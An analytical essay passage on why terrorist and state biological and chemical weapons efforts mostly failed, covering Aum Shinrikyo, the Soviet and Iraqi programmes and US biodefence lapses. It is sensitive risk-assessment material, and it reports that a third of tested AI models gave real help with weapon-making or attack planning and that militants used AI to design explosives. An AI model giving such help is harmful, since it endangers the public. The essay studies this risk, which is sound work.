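But the destruction of the sarin wasn't entirely luck, because Aum destroyed it out of fear of the police. The weakness of the police also supports both readings. A threat model shouldn't assume an alert defender, but Aum had years of unusual freedom and still never made a working biological weapon. A similar group under closer watch would probably have less time to learn.

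There is much better evidence that Aum learned in chemistry than in biology. Its chemical program progressed from a sprayer that poisoned its own operators to two lethal attacks. In biology, Aum mostly changed its methods without finding out what was wrong. Rosenau's reading therefore seems closer to the evidence for biological weapons, at least for groups that have to teach themselves. Extending that reading to chemical weapons, or to a group that starts with the right specialist, would be reckless.

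### Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and ricin

Al-Qaeda also had money, laboratories and scientists. Harmouch (2026) writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and later trained operatives in chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan. She reports that the uranium was judged genuine after tests in Cyprus, though other analysts think al-Qaeda probably bought radioactive waste. US officials believed that Osama bin Laden almost certainly had access to the nerve agent VX. Al-Qaeda never carried out a mass-casualty attack with any of these materials, but the fear that it might get such weapons from a state was one of the arguments for invading Iraq in 2003.

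The war that followed helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off a series of chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. US forces responded far more actively than the Japanese police had, tracking chlorine supplies and killing or capturing many of the bomb makers.

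Islamic State grew out of the same group and had far greater resources. It collected taxes, drew some 40,000 recruits from around the world, and at its height had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine weapons dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, a chemical weapon from the First World War, but only at relatively low concentrations. Despite its resources, its chemical weapons were not much more sophisticated than its predecessor's.

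Several smaller plots involved ricin, a poison from castor beans. The police stopped one in Britain in 2003 and another in Cologne in 2018, and in 2025 Indian authorities in Gujarat arrested a doctor with links to Islamic State. None of these plotters released any ricin. Many of the attempts in Righetti's database did succeed in obtaining a CBRN weapon, but killing many people with one evidently requires much more.

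### Why terrorists choose simple weapons

Most terrorists never pursue mass-casualty weapons, and lack of education doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied 335 terrorists and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had been to university. But engineers can also see that a gun or a truck is more likely to work than a mass-casualty weapon.

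In a 2007 framework, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed the qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, including being destructive, reliable, easy to obtain, simple and reasonably safe for its user. Biological weapons do badly on most of this list. A longer project also gives the police more chances to find it. Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks and a biological weapon months.

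Simple attacks can also kill more people than Aum's sarin attacks did. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, more than twice as many as Aum killed in Matsumoto and Tokyo combined. A man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans in 2025.

These choices make the base rate hard to interpret. If capable terrorists choose guns, the number of attempts (N in the formula of Anterola and colleagues) stays small, and the few attempts that occur are poor evidence of what those terrorists could have achieved. The record then overrepresents groups with unusual reasons for wanting exotic weapons, such as Aum, whose strange beliefs also made it bad at building them. Bleek counts only two known cases of non-state actors trying to make and spread this type of biological weapon, Aum and the anthrax letters,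 which is very little data for estimating the chance of success.

N could also change suddenly. Suppose a terrorist wants only to kill as many people as possible, and consider some invented numbers. A shooting has an 80% chance of killing ten people, for an expected toll of eight. A biological attack has a 1% chance of killing 500, for an expected toll of five, so the terrorist chooses the shooting. If better tools raise the 1% to 3%, the expected toll of the biological attack rises to 15, and the terrorist chooses that instead. We could not have predicted this switch from the record of past attacks. Real groups also care about reliability, publicity and habit, so they would probably switch more slowly. But a low base rate reflects the options terrorists had at the time, and it could become outdated before a single attack succeeds.

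### Whether AI will end this record

Terrorism analysts disagreed in 2026 about the risk of terrorists using mass-casualty weapons. The more worried ones accept that terrorists have mostly failed with these weapons, but think this was because of high technical barriers that AI and synthetic biology are now lowering. Harmouch also argues that the barriers which once confined such weapons to states are eroding. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI system had designed 16 new viruses. They were not human pathogens, and making them still took a specialised laboratory. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about mass-casualty weapons and found that a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

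Some of the worried analysts also find the danger more credible because the warnings come from AI executives, whereas the warnings before the Iraq war came from politicians. This argument is weak because the executives, though they know what their systems can do, have no special knowledge of whether a terrorist cell could carry out the rest of the plan.

More sceptical analysts reply that generative AI has so far made terrorists' existing work more efficient without giving them new kinds of weapon. Terrorists have often been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but for attacks they prefer cheap and familiar methods. The sceptics also say that, although President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. They add that spending money and attention on hypothetical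 catastrophes leaves less for ordinary counterterrorism.

This is a useful check on worst-case scenarios, but it relies heavily on the past record, and militants appear to be learning to use AI for practical work. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. A 2026 account on Lawfare, a national security website, describes militant commanders asking AI how to service and troubleshoot an unfamiliar weapon by typing in its model and serial number. Previously they had to wait for advice from contacts in Islamic State or for a trainer to arrive.

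Aum's leaders couldn't consult a specialist without risking exposure. An AI system might have given them a second opinion without adding another member to the conspiracy, although the company running the system might have noticed their questions. The system would have helped less with the problems caused by rank, since Endo kept control of the biological programme through years of failure and could have ignored the advice.

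## State biological weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq

A government can hire the specialists whom Aum Shinrikyo couldn't approach. It can also build factories, train people for decades and work without police interference. If police pressure and a lack of specialists had been Aum's only problems, state programmes should have gone well.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that biological weapons programmes mostly went badly. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and compared the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes with one another and with Aum Shinrikyo's. In her view, germs, equipment and published papers are fairly easy to get but hard to use. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so the work depends on tacit knowledge, which a badly arranged organisation will fail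 to create or pass on.

### The largest programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It began around 1928 and continued for some months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts its cost at $35 billion, about fifty times her figure for the American programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent more than a decade on a history of the programme, found that it had employed tens of thousands of people (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the programme's last two decades. Some of them operated behind the front of a civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat.

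The Soviet government badly damaged its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, recounts that the founder, Yakov Fishman, was purged under Stalin in 1937. The secret police arrested many microbiologists, partly to use them as cheap labour in prison laboratories. Until 1964 the state also backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and it banned biologists from teaching the subject. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it.

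Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected chemist, helped to save the Soviet biological weapons programme. Around 1970 he persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Several former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little interest in weapons as such, and wanted influence and money for the Soviet biology he favoured. If they were right, the biggest biological weapons programme in history was partly a way to get funding for biology.

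The Soviet programme was also partly a response to a threat that no longer existed. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States announced the end of its own programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but expanded its programme anyway. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in compulsory briefings that the Americans were still working on such weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets thought Washington had cleverly moved the research into universities and companies.

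This looks like the bias Jervis described towards seeing coordinated plans. But self-interest probably mattered too. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme was over, and notes that military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength in ways that helped generals get money.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

The Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan had to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already designed. The designers sent full written instructions and samples. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) reports that the plant still needed five years, and she uses the case to question fears about AI.

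The staff lacked some know-how that the designers had never written down, and they learned it only when a team from the design institute came to Stepnogorsk and worked beside them. The instructions also described a process that worked in a different building, with different equipment, supplies and people. Adapting it took three more years of experiments and tests, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

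Experts who leave something essential out of their instructions often don't know they are doing it. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives an example from physics. Soviet physicists measured the quality of sapphire crystals by hanging them from a greased thread, and their results were so good that some Western colleagues thought they were made up. After the Cold War, a Russian visitor to a British laboratory showed his hosts how he greased the thread with oil from his own skin. The British group still needed about a year to match the results.

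Experts also took a long time to learn new work. When the Soviet government set up the Vector institute in the 1970s, it recruited accomplished virologists from Novosibirsk. She calls them sub-experts. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her they had needed around two decades.

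Historians disagree about whether the Soviet anthrax weapon was still in development when production moved to Stepnogorsk, and this affects how much the case proves. Zilinskas describes the military institute at Sverdlovsk, whose production work moved to Stepnogorsk after an accident, as a place for mass-producing agents for weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley maintains that the anthrax weapon was still in development at the time of the accident. If Zilinskas is right, the five years were spent moving a process that already worked, and the case is very strong evidence for tacit knowledge. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, some of that time went on unfinished development, which makes her own best example rather weaker.

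### The price of secrecy

A visit from the designers solved much of the problem at Stepnogorsk, but such visits weren't routine, mostly because of secrecy. Soviet planners avoided direct links between institutes so that nobody would know too much. A scientist with a problem often didn't know who else was in the programme, and so couldn't ask the person who had already solved it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, the article that preceded her book, argues that covert programmes suffer most from this because staying hidden restricts the spread of knowledge.

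The KGB, the Communist Party and the state-run trade unions all had representatives inside the facilities. Janne Nolan, reviewing the book, writes that this led some researchers to falsify results to protect themselves or their project, and others to carry out orders that they knew would fail (Nolan (2015), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*). Results improved when the authorities relaxed the rules and let scientists talk to each other, but they did this only occasionally, when they badly wanted progress on something.

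That last observation is useful because it compares the Soviet programme with itself. The country, the scientists and the organisms stayed the same, and the work went better with less secrecy. But it isn't a controlled experiment, because the authorities relaxed the rules for projects they cared about, and those projects may also have had more money and better staff.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military plant at Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages, and at least 68 people died. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, calls it the deadliest anthrax epidemic known. Ken Alibek, who later became a senior manager of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that one shift had taken out a clogged air filter, nobody recorded this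 in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without it. Alibek wasn't there and heard the story from others.

The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and as late as 1988 Soviet officials were presenting the meat story to scientists in the United States, some of whom found it plausible. The US government had suspected a weapons accident since 1980 but couldn't prove it. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, admitted as Russian president in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. Local pathologists had helped by keeping notes and tissue samples from the autopsies.

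A threat model that assigned the Soviet Union a single level of competence would have got this episode wrong. Staff at the plant failed to keep track of a filter, but the state managed to keep the cause of the outbreak in dispute for thirteen years.

The leak also became central to an argument about Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) published four reviews of the book with her reply. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, pointed out that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people had the wind been blowing towards the city centre. The book dates large-scale testing of the anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so the Soviet programme nearly caused a catastrophe years before it had a finished weapon by her standard.

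She replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident and that an agent becomes a weapon only with a means of delivery that spreads it without destroying it and can cause mass casualties. That definition is reasonable for a historian of weapons programmes, but it does not resolve Hymans' underlying worry. Armies want weapons that they can aim, that act predictably and that spare their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a lot of people needs none of these qualities, so the long Soviet and American struggle to satisfy generals may make a disaster seem harder to cause than it is.

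### What the Soviet programme achieved

The reviewers were also puzzled that such a badly run programme had produced anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had called its structure "the complete opposite" of what is needed to use knowledge well. In her reply, she agreed that the programme had developed a variety of weapons from natural germs and made important scientific discoveries, and credited this to certain institute directors and politicians who found ways around the system. In the introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden cites a defector's figure of hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Such figures are hard to check, but nobody in the debate doubts that the Soviet Union could produce on an industrial scale.

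Sources disagree more about genetic engineering, the programme's main aim in its last two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* lists genetically altered, antibiotic-resistant pathogens among the programme's capabilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says this work never got beyond an exploratory phase. Both may be true, since a pathogen altered in a laboratory still needs much more work to become a weapon. But an analyst who counted the work as a success would reach a very different estimate from one who counted it as a failure.

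The programme's clearest success was staying hidden. The West learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, almost two decades after the treaty. Because the programme was illegal, the Soviet government classified it more tightly than its nuclear weapons, and few people even on the General Staff knew about it. Zilinskas notes that American researchers interviewed former high-level Soviet planners and analysts about strategy between 1990 and 1993, and that the two volumes of results don't contain the word "biological".

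The rules that kept the Soviet programme hidden were largely the ones that slowed its science. A lone attacker who is skilled in the laboratory may well be skilled at hiding too, as some of Righetti's reviewers suggested. But in a large organisation, better secrecy can mean worse science, because each measure that protects the secret makes it harder for people to learn from each other. The Soviet Union had the resources to absorb the loss of years and billions to this. An analyst whose threat model gives a poorer group both excellent science and excellent secrecy is assuming something that even the Soviet Union didn't achieve.

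### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's biological programme involved about a hundred people. It began with a fairly good scientific base, but the regime replaced many of the professionals with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath party. Those who remained often had the wrong training. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the programme had chosen to work on bacteria, but its staff included a cancer specialist and someone with a background in virology. She concludes that the bombs it produced after twenty years would have destroyed most of their own contents.

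After the Gulf War of 1991, however, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much bigger than Western intelligence had expected. One of its methods for enriching uranium dated from the American bomb project of the 1940s. The United States had long since abandoned that method as inefficient, but Iraq could build the equipment largely by itself. Western analysts had paid little attention to the possibility that Iraq would use the method, in effect assuming that a competent government would choose modern technology.

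The biological programme took longer to uncover. Coalition aircraft didn't bomb its main factory, Al Hakam, because nobody outside Iraq had identified it. When inspectors visited in 1991, Iraq told them the factory made animal feed. Iraq denied producing any biological agents until July 1995, when inspectors confronted it with records of imports too large for its hospitals to have used. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

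Outsiders had underestimated Iraq's effort and its ability to hide its programme, but a low opinion of the weapons' quality would have been about right.

### Iraq in 2003

The second error grew partly out of the first. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and that most parts of it were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the American government and found no such programme. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and had given up the programme in the mid-1990s.

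Several official inquiries examined how this had happened. In Britain, the Butler review (2004) found that analysts tended to over-react to earlier mistakes. A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) similarly found that American analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. The US Senate's intelligence committee (2004) described how analysts had explained away missing evidence. They knew that Iraq was good at deception, so when they saw no weapons, they concluded that Iraq had hidden them well.

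Assuming that an enemy is very good at secrecy is dangerous because it can make a threat model impossible to refute, since finding nothing then counts as a sign of the enemy's competence. The assumption wasn't foolish in Iraq's case, because Iraq had hidden a factory for years. But analysts needed to say what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing, and they mostly didn't.

Intelligence analysts also credited Iraq with too much technical skill. Their case that it had a biological weapons programme rested almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described factories on trucks. The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that he was a fabricator. For his story to be true, a country under sanctions would have had to do difficult production work in moving vehicles, when it had struggled to make effective weapons in a fixed plant with foreign supplies. Philip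 Egert, another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, blames a habit of counting materials and equipment while ignoring whether anyone can use them. The same habit would be misleading in the simpler case of Libya, which bought equipment for enriching uranium on the black market. Inspectors later found some of it still in its crates.

It was also a mistake to assume that Iraq would have documented the destruction of its weapons and shown inspectors the records to end the sanctions, as an orderly government might. Iraq had destroyed them in secret and without adequate records, so it couldn't prove what it had done. According to the Survey Group, Saddam also wanted Iran to stay unsure of what he had.

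Even with better assumptions about competence, analysts might still have concluded that Iraq had weapons. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis concluded that their inferences were wrong but plausible. In his view, good analysis would have made them much less certain, but would not have led them to say that Iraq had no weapons.

### A hard task, or badly run programmes?

Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wished that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had compared her cases in a table. She replied that a table would oversimplify how the factors interact. She is right, but a rough table still helps to show what the cases can and can't prove. The figures and judgements below are hers, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation.

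| Programme | Length | Cost | Typical staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Experts | Several weapons from natural germs, none from engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | Experts | A small arsenal that didn't meet military needs |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Sub-experts | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Sub-experts | Poisons for assassinations |
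| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Novices | No working biological weapon |

(She counts Aum's staff as novices, though Endo at least seems closer to a sub-expert.)

The American programme is the best evidence that the task itself is hard. The United States had no purges and no Lysenko, it could recruit from the best universities, and until 1969 its programme broke no treaty that it had joined. The programme still disappointed the military. But it also had management problems, including low priority, repeated reorganisations and about a dozen agencies involved in decisions. Nolan adds that in its early years it was over-classified and had much the same trouble as the Soviet programme. A democracy can also manage this kind of research badly, so even in the American case it is difficult to separate the effects of a hard task from those of bad management.

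A comparison of the Soviet and American programmes suggests that dictatorship considerably hindered the Soviet one. By the 1960s the two had achieved similar results, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, although the Soviet programme had started twenty years earlier. The purges, Lysenko's influence and the Second World War must each account for some of the lost time.

If bad management explains most of the failures, the record is less reassuring, because the next group might have a good manager. When Righetti raised this worry in an interview for Hear This Idea, she answered that secrecy itself causes bad management. A covert programme has to appoint people who won't defect, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most able. In South Africa, a dentist ran one facility because the programme's head trusted him.

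This argument is persuasive for groups that have to hide from their own neighbours, but less so for a state that controls its territory. Such a state can keep a programme secret from outsiders while letting colleagues share their work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret, but Robert Oppenheimer kept bureaucracy to a minimum at Los Alamos and encouraged people from different parts of the project to work together. The comparison is limited, because nuclear material is more predictable than bacteria.

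Freedom from political interference wasn't enough for a programme to succeed either. Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme did better than the Iraqi one because its size and disorder helped scientists avoid interference from their leaders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous. She also pointed to South Africa, where the government left the director, Wouter Basson, entirely alone and he diverted the programme's resources for personal gain. Hymans doubts that the South African programme failed, since it did its main job of supplying poisons for killing opponents of apartheid.

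Stepnogorsk and Vector seem to be better evidence than the comparison of countries. In both, capable people had help from others who already knew the work, and they still needed about five years. That supports the claim that the task is hard, though Soviet secrecy may have prolonged the work at Stepnogorsk by delaying the visit that helped. The evidence about genetic engineering is much weaker because, as Montgomery observed, the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failure to build engineered weapons does little to show whether a well-run programme could.

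Five cases are weak evidence for a theory with about eight explanatory factors, and they leave out Japan's Unit 731. The unit belonged to a brutal and secretive military regime, and according to Zilinskas, only Japan's programme was comparable in size to the Soviet one when the Second World War began. Historians blame the unit for outbreaks of disease in Chinese cities, although they disagree about how many people died. Including it would have made it harder to argue that such regimes fail at biological weapons, at least if success is measured by deaths instead of finished weapons.

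Historians can also study only known programmes, and a programme is more likely to be discovered if it is large, careless or has unhappy staff. They may therefore miss small, well-run ones. A scholar making the same comparison in 1988 would have had little reliable information about the Soviet programme, the larger of the two.

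## US biodefence failures: the 2001 anthrax letters, live anthrax shipments and the first COVID-19 tests

The Soviet and Iraqi programmes are evidence about attackers, but risk estimates also depend on defenders. The United States is a useful case because it has spent heavily on biodefence and its officials have published long, fairly frank inquiries into their own mistakes. The three episodes below show how a rich, experienced defender can fail, but not how often, because failures prompt inquiries much more often than successes do.

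### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The first letters, posted on 17 or 18 September, attracted no attention for more than two weeks. Doctors diagnosed the earliest patients with spider bites and other minor complaints. The alarm came in early October, and only because two employees of the same Florida publisher happened to enter the same hospital with what looked like pneumonia.

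The attacker posted more letters after the first diagnosis became public. Staff in a senator's office opened one of them on 15 October, but the Washington sorting centre that had handled it stayed open until 21 October. Two of the centre's workers died, the first on the day it closed. Health officials had believed that sealed letters posed little risk to the people sorting them.

The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Allah is great". Investigators searched on six continents for links to al-Qaeda and to governments with weapons programmes, and found none. Some people also thought the powder was more sophisticated than it was. In late 2001 Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, said publicly that the spores had been weaponised, which suggested that a state was involved. Later tests contradicted him, and in 2008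 he called his statement an honest mistake.

The FBI's best-known suspect, Steven Hatfill, was the wrong man. He had worked at the same Army laboratory until 1999, had boasted that he knew how to make an anthrax weapon, and had collected an antibiotic used against the disease shortly before each mailing. Eight people gave the FBI his name within four months. Investigators eventually found an innocent explanation for the antibiotic and cleared him because he had never had access to the batch of spores they believed was the source. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

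That batch belonged to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. In 2007, after years of developing new genetic tests, the FBI traced the letters to a flask he had prepared and maintained. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access, and found that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing. His vaccine programme had been in trouble, and the attacks revived it. Prosecutors concluded he had acted alone, and were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008.

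Ivins had denied involvement, and his family and some of his friends still insisted he was innocent when the FBI closed the case, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. No court tested the evidence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) covered only the scientific evidence and found that it couldn't establish on its own where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask, but similar mutations might have arisen separately elsewhere, and the review panel thought prosecutors had overstated the link. The FBI replied that it had based its conclusion on traditional investigation as well as the science, according to the Associated Press (2011).

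### What an insider can skip

If the FBI was right, the letters are a poor guide to what an outsider could do. Ivins's employer had given him the bacteria, a laboratory and decades of practice, so he didn't have to teach himself to grow anthrax, build his own equipment or justify an order to a supplier. He also didn't need accomplices, who might have talked. These are most of the problems Aum Shinrikyo got stuck on.

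An insider can also interfere with the defence. Prosecutors wrote that Ivins emailed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nonsensical explanations for the first victim's illness. He gave the FBI questionable samples from his own flask and tried to shift suspicion onto two colleagues. He also tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only in the area where he worked, cleaned it up and told nobody.

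It is less clear how much skill the attack took. Prosecutors thought very few researchers in the country could have made the powder. The National Research Council panel found no scientific basis for judging the attacker's skill, and thought the work might have taken from two days to several months. The argument about insiders holds despite this disagreement because it is mainly about access, and only 18 laboratories were known to hold this type of anthrax. It would largely hold even if Ivins were innocent.

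In Righetti's model, an attacker with a biology PhD has a 13% chance of succeeding at both the laboratory work and the operational steps. An insider with a 90% chance at each would have an 81% chance overall, about six times higher. Insiders could still add little to the total risk, because there are far fewer of them than biology PhDs. Employers also vet them, which ought to make them less likely to intend an attack.

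But the one known case suggests a higher rate of attack among insiders. Suppose 10,000 people had this kind of access for 25 years and one of them attacked. That would be four attacks a year per million people, compared with Righetti's figure of 0.3 for PhDs. A single case can't establish a rate, and anthrax falls outside his model because it doesn't spread from person to person. Still, an analyst who treats insiders as ordinary PhDs is almost certainly underestimating their competence, and may be underestimating their intent too.

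After 2001 the United States put far more money into biodefence research, which also gave more people access to dangerous germs. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette asked whether the country needed 200 laboratories working with anthrax, many of which had thought that their anthrax was dead.

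### Live anthrax in the post

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and sent them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. In May 2015 a private company found that some of the spores in its delivery were still alive.

Dugway had prepared 86 batches of anthrax since 2004 and issued a "death certificate" for each, stating that the spores were dead. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), staff retested the 33 remaining batches and found live spores in 17. Samples from those batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries over 12 years. More than half of these laboratories had received them from another recipient. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the number of live shipments at 575.

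Dugway was supposed to test each batch after irradiation to catch any surviving spores. A Pentagon review found that Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the four military laboratories that handled anthrax (CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*). Dugway also tested very soon after irradiation, when damaged spores might not yet have recovered enough to grow.

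Testing a 5% sample of a batch can easily miss live spores when few survive. If ten live spores are spread at random through the batch, the chance of missing all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and if there is only one, the chance is 95%. The regulations effectively required a guarantee that a batch was completely dead, but the Army's investigators pointed out that nobody could guarantee this without testing the whole batch, which would use it up.

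Inside Defense reported in July 2015 that the Pentagon's reviewers thought staff had followed their protocols but the protocols were deficient. But that December, the Army's investigators described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008, managers who played down accidents or blamed outsiders, and staff who had manipulated some of the documents used to certify that spores were dead. The investigators couldn't show that any of this had caused the live shipments, because scientists didn't know enough about how to kill spores reliably or how well damaged spores recover.

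Other checks also failed. Inspectors came every two or three years, but they announced their visits and looked at written procedures and cleanliness without reviewing how Dugway made its product. The recipients could have tested what they received, but for more than a decade none reported a problem, presumably because they trusted the certificates.

The recipients relied on the laboratory's test, and the inspectors didn't examine that test closely, so the test, the inspections and the recipients together were barely better than one safeguard. An analyst who treated them as three independent safeguards, each with a 20% chance of missing live anthrax, would calculate that all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time.

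Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the Army concluded that the low concentrations and other safety measures had kept the public safe. The failure to learn is perhaps more worrying than the shipments. DeGette reminded her colleagues that they had held similar hearings in 2007, 2009 and 2014, the last after the CDC had potentially exposed dozens of its own researchers to live anthrax. By March 2018 the Pentagon reported carrying out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no way of measuring whether the changes worked.

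### The first COVID-19 tests

The CDC had traditionally led the development of tests for new diseases in the United States, so people had reason to expect the same in 2020. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January. The CDC began work on a test within days and started sending kits to public health laboratories on 5 February. Several laboratories soon reported positive results from samples that contained no virus.

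The kit was designed to detect three stretches of the virus's genes. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, traced the false positives to two unrelated mistakes. An artificial copy of viral material had contaminated one component while it was in a research laboratory for a quality check. Another component had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick together and produce a signal on their own. When the team, who mostly worked at the CDC, retested kits from the first batch, the contaminated component gave false positives in 2% of samples and the badly designed one in 97%. The CDC had included the badly designed component partly as a backup in case the virus mutated, and eventually solved the problem by removing it.

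The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS) examined the failure in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory in charge normally had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. It did research and had no written procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

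Under pressure to work quickly, the lead laboratory insisted that another CDC laboratory make the test ingredients and the artificial viral material at the same time, although that laboratory usually kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination. The CDC then shipped the kits before finishing its quality control. Much of the CDC's performance in January 2020 depended on one small laboratory, though an analyst who judged the agency's competence by its thousands of staff and budget of billions of dollars would have rated it very highly.

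Other laboratories could have filled the gap if the rules had allowed it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) explains that once the health secretary had declared an emergency on 31 January, anyone marketing a COVID-19 test needed an emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This procedure is meant to get products into use faster than the FDA's normal review, but for weeks the only authorised test was the CDC's. Until other laboratories could get their kits to work, only one laboratory in the country, at the CDC, could test patients.

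The FDA was slow to notice the shortage of tests. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories using the tests, and it learned of the problem from the news. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. MedTech Dive reported that new kits began going out on 28 February, 23 days after the first ones. On 29 February, the FDA began letting certain laboratories use their own tests before it had authorised those tests.

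The strict rule was meant to protect the quality of tests, which the inspector general later found had suffered under the FDA's looser policies. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) recommended that the FDA decide before the next emergency when it will allow unauthorised tests.

The CDC still had a working kit within two months of the genome's publication, which it said was faster than in earlier outbreaks. Few people would have cared about a three-week delay in another year.

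### The country ranked first

The Global Health Security Index gave little reason to expect these problems with testing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit, scoring 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and scored 98.2 for detection and reporting. President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference on 26 February 2020, when most public health laboratories still couldn't test for the virus.

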